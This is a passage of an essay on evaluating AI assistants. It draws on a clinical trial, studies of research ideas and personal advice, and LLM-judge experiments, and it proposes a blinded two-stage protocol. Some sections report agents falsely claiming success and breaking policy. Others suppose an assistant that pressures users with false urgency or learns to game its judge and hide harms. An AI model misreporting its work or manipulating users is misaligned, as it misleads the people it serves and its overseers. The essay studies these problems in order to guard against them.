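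The paper doesn't report failure rates by clinic, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose that without AI, treatment fails for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. Across the two clinics together, the failure rate is

without AI: (0.04 × 401 + 0.01 × 585) / 986 = 2.2%

with AI: (0.03 × 1,088 + 0.0075 × 90) / 1,178 = 2.8%

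The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, but it is still imprecise. If the failure rate without AI is 2.0%, the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 means that the rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.1%, a reduction of nearly half, to 2.2%, a slight increase.

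### Did care improve, or only the notes?

The ratings and the results may have differed because the reviewers were rating notes that the AI had helped shape. The tool prompts officers to fill gaps in the record, and the reviewers then rated how complete the record was. Their ratings of diagnosis and treatment also depended on what the officer wrote. A diagnosis looks more convincing when the note lists the symptoms that support it, whether or not the patient's care changed.

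This probably explains some of the improvement, but care seems to have changed too. The 2025 reviewers found incorrect main diagnoses and wrong medicines less often in the AI group, and better wording can't easily hide a wrong medicine. In the 2026 trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. However, the researchers did this analysis after the fact, and lower spending doesn't always mean better prescribing.

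The trial's prescribing measures could have been more informative because they concern what officers did for patients, but none showed a clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it, where correct treatment sometimes meant no antibiotic. This comparison included only 315 patients, and its adjusted odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55. The comparison of incorrect malaria prescriptions included only 59 patients, and its interval was 0.17 to 3.43. These results don't support the higher ratings of treatment plans, but they are too uncertain to contradict them.

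Officers also didn't always take the tool's advice. In the 1,000 cases with red alerts, the panel considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. So patients may not have received the tool's full benefit in many of the visits where it could have helped most.

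### How many patients a trial would need

Care may also have improved without the trial being able to detect the benefit. Every note can receive a better or worse rating, but only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the calculation is

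n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

These 10,800 patients per arm would be enough only if patients' results were independent. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. The same adjustment raises the requirement to about 16,200 patients per arm, and the trial had about 4,700.

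The researchers had planned to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. By the formula, that requires about 2,300 patients per arm, or 3,500 after allowing for clustering. If the true fall was from 2.0% to 1.5%, their trial had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

NPR quotes Bilal Mateen, a co-author, as saying that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The trial paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 for modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation or death. Treatment failure was about six times as common as those events, so a trial measuring it could be much smaller, at 32,400 patients, but that is still more than three times the number enrolled.

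### Better care that makes no difference in two weeks

The remaining possibility is that the tool improved care in ways that don't affect patients within 14 days. Most primary care patients have common illnesses, many of which go away without treatment. A more accurate diagnosis of a cold won't change how soon the patient recovers. A fuller history may help the next clinician, and treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later. But the trial found no increase in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, so there is no direct evidence of that benefit.

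Patients' results can count against good decisions. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they feel they haven't received the medicine they need. The 2026 trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure, so an officer who correctly refused antibiotics for a virus may have been more likely to have a failure recorded than one who prescribed them.

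All three explanations could be partly true. The ratings alone aren't good evidence that patients benefited, since the notes had been shaped by the tool. But it would also be wrong to conclude from the trial that the tool doesn't help, because the best estimate is a modest benefit and the study was too small to confirm one. Other data could help to separate the explanations:

| Data | If only the notes improved | If care improved but failures were too rare | If care improved but two weeks is too short |
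|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by actors with a scripted illness, scored on what the officer asks, examines and prescribes | No difference | Better with AI | Better with AI |
| Treatment failure within 14 days, with 16,200 patients per arm | No difference | Fewer failures with AI | No difference |
| Health a year later, especially for patients with chronic conditions | No difference | Possibly better with AI | Better with AI |

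The actors would provide the most useful evidence for the least money. Researchers would know the correct diagnosis and treatment in advance and could score what happened in the room without reading the officer's notes. Pharmacy records for all patients would also help show whether patients received the medicines in their treatment plans.

Rewriting the notes in a single format would be less informative. If an officer copied a thorough treatment plan from the tool but didn't carry it out, the plan would still be in the rewritten note.

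Researchers could also check whether patients with better-rated notes had fewer treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish the ratings and clinical outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed visits. But if those visits were typical, they include only about 42 failures, so even a fairly strong relationship could be hard to detect.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a study of research ideas in which every project received a second score, so rare events weren't a problem. The ideas came from the earlier study in which Si's team rewrote human and AI ideas in the same style and reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned one of these ideas, 19 of them human and 24 AI. Each researcher carried out the idea, spending about 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper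 about the results. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from rated the papers and the code.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

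Scores for the AI ideas fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, while scores for the human ideas barely changed except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures. A laboratory that had chosen projects by the first set of scores would have preferred the AI ideas and not gained the advantage it expected.

It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored higher after the projects were finished, but none of the differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. That analysis overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent, as with patients of one clinical officer. Four or five reviewers rated each project, and a weak idea lowered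 all of its scores.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that were high by luck to fall when measured again, doesn't seem to explain the drop. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics instead of picking the highest-rated ones, and the selected ideas had novelty scores close to the averages in the full study (5.78 compared with 5.64 for AI ideas, and 4.91 compared with 4.84 for human ideas). A stricter second group of reviewers can't explain it either, because they should have lowered the scores of AI and human ideas about equally.

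### Why style can't explain the drop

Style alone is also an unlikely explanation. The first reviewers saw only the rewritten proposals, so livelier prose or more headings didn't give the AI ideas their lead. Traces of style may have survived the rewriting, but to explain the result they would have had to add more than a point to several scores. The second reviewers read papers by human researchers, who had been randomly assigned to human or AI ideas. Reviewers also rated the two groups' code equally highly and thought the groups had followed the original ideas equally closely.

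The main difference was what the reviewers could check. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method beat simpler ones, how much computing it needed and which comparisons were missing.

Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive. In six of them, the researchers replaced planned evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring. The planned study with native speakers was a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. But removing all six ideas didn't change the conclusions, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the drop.

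Style normalisation can't prevent this kind of error, because the reviewers were responding to the content. The same thing could happen with the warehouse records. If a manager writes that he will have the roof surveyed before signing, a judge may give him credit for being careful, even though the charity can't afford a survey. To avoid this error, the judge would need to know whether the survey took place.

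The second score is still a rating, not a direct measure of how useful the research was. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. But the study gives a good reason to distrust a lead measured only by rating proposals.

### Personal advice that people followed

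*When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 paper, describes two studies with 210 participants in which experts compared chatbots' personal advice with the most popular answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots higher overall and considered their advice warmer and more effective. The experts didn't observe what happened to anyone who took the advice.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and followed them for two to three weeks. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies.

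The transcripts looked good. A model trained on professionals' ratings checked every message for harmful advice, and the researchers reviewed those it flagged. Only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and a filter stopped these from reaching participants. At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

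People's later opinions were less favourable to the personal advice. The two groups gave about the same ratings when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. The researchers also combined ten questionnaires into a well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 points (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

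An evaluator who counted how often people took the advice would therefore have reported a success. A survey of users without the control group could also have been misleading. People who said they had followed the personal advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. But the same was true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. Following any advice may be good for people, or those who were already ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

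Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, people given personalised advice had slightly higher well-being than those given advice without personalisation, but no higher than the control group.

These results are a limited test of the advice. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened without one. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. General well-being is also an indirect measure of whether advice was good. Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor about a mole may have made a good decision without feeling any happier two weeks later.

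Users' opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the help. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed their views of the chatbot's usefulness and competence more than personalised answers did. A short trial and a long one could therefore give different results for the same assistant.

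Evaluators still often rely on transcripts and immediate opinions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots that help patients prepare for a medical appointment, and was offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated conversations with two structured assistants as more comprehensive than those with a minimally prompted chatbot, and users of the structured assistants more often said they felt prepared. But the clinicians rated the conversations on predefined preparation steps, which could favour an assistant built around those steps, and the users answered before their appointments. A better test would be to ask the doctors after the appointment whether the patient had raised the most important concerns, without telling them which chatbot the patient had used.

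## Whether the judge should ever see the transcript

Evaluators who have scored the leases and the decision records usually still have the transcripts in a folder. The argument for keeping them from the judge has four premises:

1. The evaluation is meant to find out whether an assistant leads people to better decisions.
2. The transcript adds style, and style changes judges' scores.
3. Judges can't reliably discount the style.
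4. Anything the transcript shows about the quality of the decision is also available from the decision record.

If all four are true, a judge who reads the transcript learns nothing useful and becomes easier to mislead. The experiments with markup, length and tone leave little doubt that style changes scores, at least in close comparisons, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

### Whether judges can discount style

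A judge who knows about the problem might look past the wording. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether LLM judges can do so when an AI agent falsely claims to have finished a job. The conversations came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program then checks the database. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 36% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

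Five judge models read a sample of 295 conversations and assessed whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| What the judges received | Best score among the judges |
|---|---|
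| The full conversation | 0.58 |
| The conversation and a checklist | 0.58 |
| The conversation and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.59 |
| Only the customer's requests and the output of the agent's tools | 0.61 |
| The conversation and the full specification of the task | 0.63 |
| The conversation without the agent's last message | 0.64 |

Neither better instructions nor less text made the judges reliable, yet the transcripts contained the information they needed. A simple program that Advani trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It had the advantage of learning from conversations labelled with the true result, and its score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on the airline conversations and tested it on the shop conversations, or the reverse.

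The test was hard by design, because Advani identified the false claims by their confident closing phrases, so every failure in this comparison sounded like a success. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. A second benchmark adds little evidence. The best judge scored 0.54 on it, but both groups of cases were failures, so a judge that recognised every failure would have scored about 0.5.

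The results therefore support hiding transcripts from judges like these, but they don't prove that no judge could read them fairly. The evaluators in the warehouse study don't need to risk showing a judge the transcript, because they can look up the expected cost of each lease. A judge doesn't have to work out whether an assistant was right to say "A is clearly your best option."

### Aims other than better decisions

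Many organisations also want an assistant to treat its users properly, so the premise about the purpose of the evaluation is too narrow for them. People who test software agents have met the same difficulty. Anthropic's guide and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* both favour checking the outcome of a complex task over checking for a rigid sequence of tool calls, but both companies also consider how the agent reached the outcome. Google recommends an LLM judge that evaluates whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". Anthropic says a test of a conversational agent should also measure the interaction itself. In its refund example, one grader checks that the refund went through and another checks that the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

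*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how much a check of the final state can miss. Three models acted as customer service agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An LLM judge checked each full conversation for six kinds of violation, such as breaking the company's policy, inventing a policy, misreporting data or ignoring what the customer wanted. A success counted only if the judge found no violations.

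| Agent | Retail: final state correct | Retail: correct and no violation | Airline: final state correct | Airline: correct and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and the task, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi when judged by final state, but lower once violations counted.

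The exact figures deserve some caution because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents and came out best. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts. However, those checks can't show how many violations it missed, in its own conversations or in the others. The method also treats a minor misstatement as seriously as an unauthorised refund. Even so, the hand checks are strong evidence that many correct results came with serious faults.

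In an AI-assisted decision, some faults of this kind would lead to a worse choice and lower the score, but others would leave the decision unchanged. Suppose an assistant tells a manager that landlords always pay for roofs. He signs lease A, where the landlord does pay, and gets full marks. The following year, still believing this, he signs a lease elsewhere and has to pay for a new roof himself.

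Manipulation can go unnoticed in the same way. An assistant might falsely claim that the offer for A expires at midnight, and the manager might sign the best lease because he believes it. Breaches of privacy may not affect the choice either. If the assistant asks for the volunteers' medical details and the manager supplies them, his decision record will still contain only a lease, some costs and a confidence level.

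A third harm, growing dependence, is hard to detect even with the transcript. A manager who asks the assistant to do everything may be saving time or may no longer be able to read a dossier. To find out which, the evaluators would have to have him work through a new dossier without the assistant some months later.

### Right answers for bad reasons

A manager may also choose A because it comes first in the dossier. A judge using only the answer key can't distinguish him from someone who added up the costs, and reading his record will help only if he is honest about his reasons.

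The transcript does not reliably show how a manager reasoned. A manager who never asked the assistant about costs may have worked them out on paper, and one who asked many good questions may have ignored the answers. Cao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own judge, which read the whole conversation, could not detect an agent that behaved correctly on the basis of flawed reasoning.

Evaluators could run a better test by giving a random half of the managers in each arm a second version of the dossier that lists A last instead of first. If 60% choose A when it comes first and 35% when it comes last, its position accounts for a 25-point difference. The comparison doesn't identify which managers had bad reasons, but it shows which assistant's users are more likely to have them, without anyone having to read a conversation.

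### How hard the task was and who did the work

Sometimes the judge is scoring the person, not the assistant. johnsonjamesk's 2026 essay *The judge gets flattered first* describes a simulation in which candidates play a customer success manager and an AI plays a client who is about to leave. One candidate made little effort and another worked hard at the problem, but the LLM judge gave them almost the same score.

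The essay's sample conversation suggests how seeing the transcript could mislead the judge. The client complains about two outages, then asks for a credit and a written plan to prevent more of them. The candidate agrees to both. The answer is good, but the client had already diagnosed the problem and proposed the solution. The judge might credit the candidate with something the client said, or think better of the candidate because the client's language is polished. Even a judge that avoids both mistakes can overrate the candidate if it overlooks how much of the answer the client's questions supplied. The AI client also varies from one run to the next, so candidates receive different amounts of help.

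A candidate who proposes a credit and a written plan unprompted shows more skill than one who agrees to them when the client asks, though their words may be nearly the same. Removing the AI's turns would hide this difference. The judge therefore needs those turns to work out how difficult the task was, but should never give the candidate credit for them.

To check whether a judge follows this rule, johnsonjamesk keeps the candidate's turns fixed and changes only the AI interviewer's, removing the coaching and leading questions. The judge then scores the conversation again. According to the essay, any change in the candidate's score means the judge was grading the interviewer.

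That conclusion is too strong, because it conflicts with using the AI's turns to set the difficulty. A good judge should score the same answer higher if it came with less help, so the direction of the change matters. Suppose a candidate scores 8 out of 10 with the coaching. If the score falls to 5 without it, the judge was rewarding the AI's contribution, but if it rises to 9, the judge may be allowing for difficulty correctly. A separate edit could change the AI's tone but keep its hints, and then the score should stay the same. Both edits require the candidate's replies to still make sense afterward, which rules out many conversations.

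The essay reports that a fast, cheap judge separated the two kinds of candidate once its prompt explained how to treat the AI's turns, and that the most capable models can mostly do this without the explanation. This is one practitioner's account, with no scores or sample sizes, and johnsonjamesk has not published the data.

The problem mostly disappears when evaluators compare assistants, because they then want to measure the assistant's contribution. All the managers receive the same dossier, and random assignment balances their skill across the assistants. If one assistant does nearly all the work and its users sign better leases, its higher score is justified. An employer who wants to promote the best manager still has the problem. He could let the judge read the AI's turns, give every manager the same scripted AI, or test the managers without one.

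### How people decide when they expect a judge

People may also behave differently if they know the judge won't see the transcript. Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, where people expect to justify how they decided, and outcome accountability, where they expect to answer only for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to face questions from an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

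Laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite studies in which it made people less likely to keep spending money on failing projects and made their probability estimates better calibrated. But they point out that participants in most of these experiments didn't know what the evaluators regarded as a good process, so they had to think of reasons that anyone would accept. Employees usually do know which procedures their organisation approves of, and may follow them even when those procedures are inadequate.

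*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model that predicts this difference. In the model, people who know their audience's views shift towards them because it is easy, while people who don't know them think more flexibly and criticise their own ideas in advance. If the warehouse managers learn that a judge will check their transcripts for options, trade-offs and risks, they have a reason to type questions about all three for the judge's benefit.

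Judging people only by results can encourage them to take risks at others' expense. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* summarises an experiment by Pitesa and Thau on simulated financial investments. Compared with participants who expected to explain their reasoning, those who expected to explain the outcome of their choice more often took risks that could earn them a profit and lose their client money.

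Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability led to better performance on simple ones, by 0.96. This split is uncertain because only three experiments counted as simple, one of which asked people to come up with product ideas, and results varied widely within both groups. The article also lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments, which is probably an error. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found a partly similar pattern in three studies, where process accountability improved judgement on simple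 tasks but the advantage didn't extend to complex ones.

These experiments compare what people expect to be held accountable for, not what a judge reads, so evaluators can ask managers for their reasons and still hide the transcripts from the judge. Before the managers open the dossier, the evaluators could tell them that an expert will read a short explanation of their choice. The evaluators should tell them that the goal is the lowest expected cost, but not reveal which facts are on the list or what kind of explanation the expert likes.

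### A protocol in two stages

Keeping the transcripts from the judge who scores the decisions doesn't mean that nobody should read them. Other people can read them later for a different purpose:

1. Before the study begins, write down the fact list, the scoring rule and the harms that readers will look for. Define each harm narrowly enough for a yes or no answer, and decide how common it may be before the organisation rejects the assistant.
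2. Have each manager commit to a lease, close the chat and write a decision record. If only transcripts exist, have someone who won't score anything extract the records.
3. Put the records into one format and blind them. Someone who does no judging keeps the key.
4. Have the judges score the records and guess the arm of each, so that the evaluators can calculate Bang's index.
5. Seal the scores by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team before anyone opens a transcript.
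6. Give the transcripts to other judges, who look only for the named harms. They have to quote the passage that supports each finding and may answer "can't tell". Hide the manager's final choice from them where possible, so that a good lease doesn't excuse a lie.
7. Open the key and report the decision scores and the rates of harm separately.

The sixth step lets style influence the judgment again, since a reader may be less suspicious of an assistant that looks professional. Evaluators can measure this effect by planting the same ten harmful statements in transcripts from each arm, phrased in that assistant's usual style. If readers find nine of the ten in the plain arm but only six in the headings arm, they are probably also missing more of the real harms in the headings arm.

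Reporting the results separately keeps any such error out of the decision score. Cao and colleagues instead multiply success by the result of each check, so a single violation reduces a success to zero. That suits a company that wants to reject any faulty conversation. In a comparison of decisions, multiplying would let a judge's reaction to the conversation change a score that the evaluators had tried to protect from such reactions.

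Readers may also discover that the scoring was wrong. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench until a researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After the team corrected the faults and ran the model with less restrictive software around it, the score was 95%. If the warehouse readers find a mistake in the answer key, the evaluators should correct it for both arms and publish the sealed scores next to the new ones. Otherwise the evaluators could look for mistakes only when they dislike the result.

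### The warehouse study in two stages

Suppose the evaluators follow the protocol with 100 managers in each arm. In the plain arm, 55 sign lease A, 30 sign B and 15 sign C. In the headings arm, the numbers are 75, 20 and 5. With regrets of 0, 30 and 120 thousand euros, the averages are

plain arm: 0.30 × 30 + 0.15 × 120 = 27 thousand euros

headings arm: 0.20 × 30 + 0.05 × 120 = 12 thousand euros

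The headings assistant saves 15,000 euros per decision, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5,000 to 25,000. The evaluators seal this result and then give the transcripts to readers, who look for three harms: false claims of urgency, requests for personal data that the decision doesn't require, and advice not to consult anyone else.

| Harm | Plain arm | Headings arm |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of urgency | 1 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
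| Unnecessary request for personal data | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Advice not to consult anyone else | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The headings assistant leads to better leases, but it also puts false pressure on about one manager in eight. If nine of those twelve managers signed A, their records would look excellent. A judge who saw only the decisions would have recommended the assistant without reservation.

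The false urgency may have caused some of the savings by hurrying managers into the lease that the assistant recommended. The evaluators can't test this by excluding those twelve managers, because the assistant may have pressured mainly people who hesitated, and the remaining 88 would then no longer be comparable with the plain arm. They would have to remove the false claims from the assistant and repeat the study.

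The zeros in the last row may also not mean that the harms never occur. A harm that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 100 transcripts (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). It takes about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. When there are too many conversations to read, a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common a harm is, and a program like Advani's can search the rest. On tau2-bench, flagging the most suspicious 10% of conversations caught 72% of the false claims of success, compared with 13% for the best LLM judge. Half of the flags were false alarms, so people would still have to check them.

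### When the score trains a model

All of this assumes that the evaluators are measuring an assistant that stays the same. If developers use the scores to improve it, they can turn a small leak into a large one. Suppose they produce many versions of an assistant and keep the one with the highest score. The versions differ little in how much they improve decisions (a standard deviation of 0.3 points) but a lot in style (two steps on the scale of visible structure). The judge adds half a point per step, so style contributes a standard deviation of one point to the score. If the two vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the share of the winner's lead that comes from better decisions is on average

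0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 8%

The other 92% comes from style, which each further round of selection would favour again. johnsonjamesk therefore warns that testing for leaks has to continue as long as training does, because a model in training can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Advani's results suggest that some of these would be easy to find. In a preliminary test, rewriting an agent's admission of failure as a confident claim of success changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, for both the LLM judges and the trained detectors.

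Hiding the transcript removes the most obvious thing to tailor to the judge, but people and assistants can also tailor the decision records, improving them without changing the decisions. If records that mention repair costs score higher, an assistant might learn to end every conversation with a sentence for the manager to copy, such as "I chose A because it has the lowest total cost after repairs." The manager may paste it without understanding it. Training could also teach the assistant to get its users to write "70% confident" if the judge gives higher scores to modest numbers.

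Developers can more safely base the reward on the choice itself, scored by regret over many dossiers that vary in which lease is best and why. After the chat has closed, they can test what managers know with questions the assistant hasn't seen. They should also keep some dossiers and judges out of the training. If scores rise in training but not on the reserved cases, the assistant has probably learned to please the judge.

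If the reward depends only on the choice, an assistant that frightens managers into signing A earns as much as one that explains the costs, and more if fear works better. Reading transcripts for harms therefore matters more in training than in a one-off comparison. But if developers subtract points for every harm that readers find, the assistant can earn more by avoiding harm or by making it harder to notice. At least one group of readers should report only to the people who decide whether to release the assistant, and developers should never use that group's findings in the reward.
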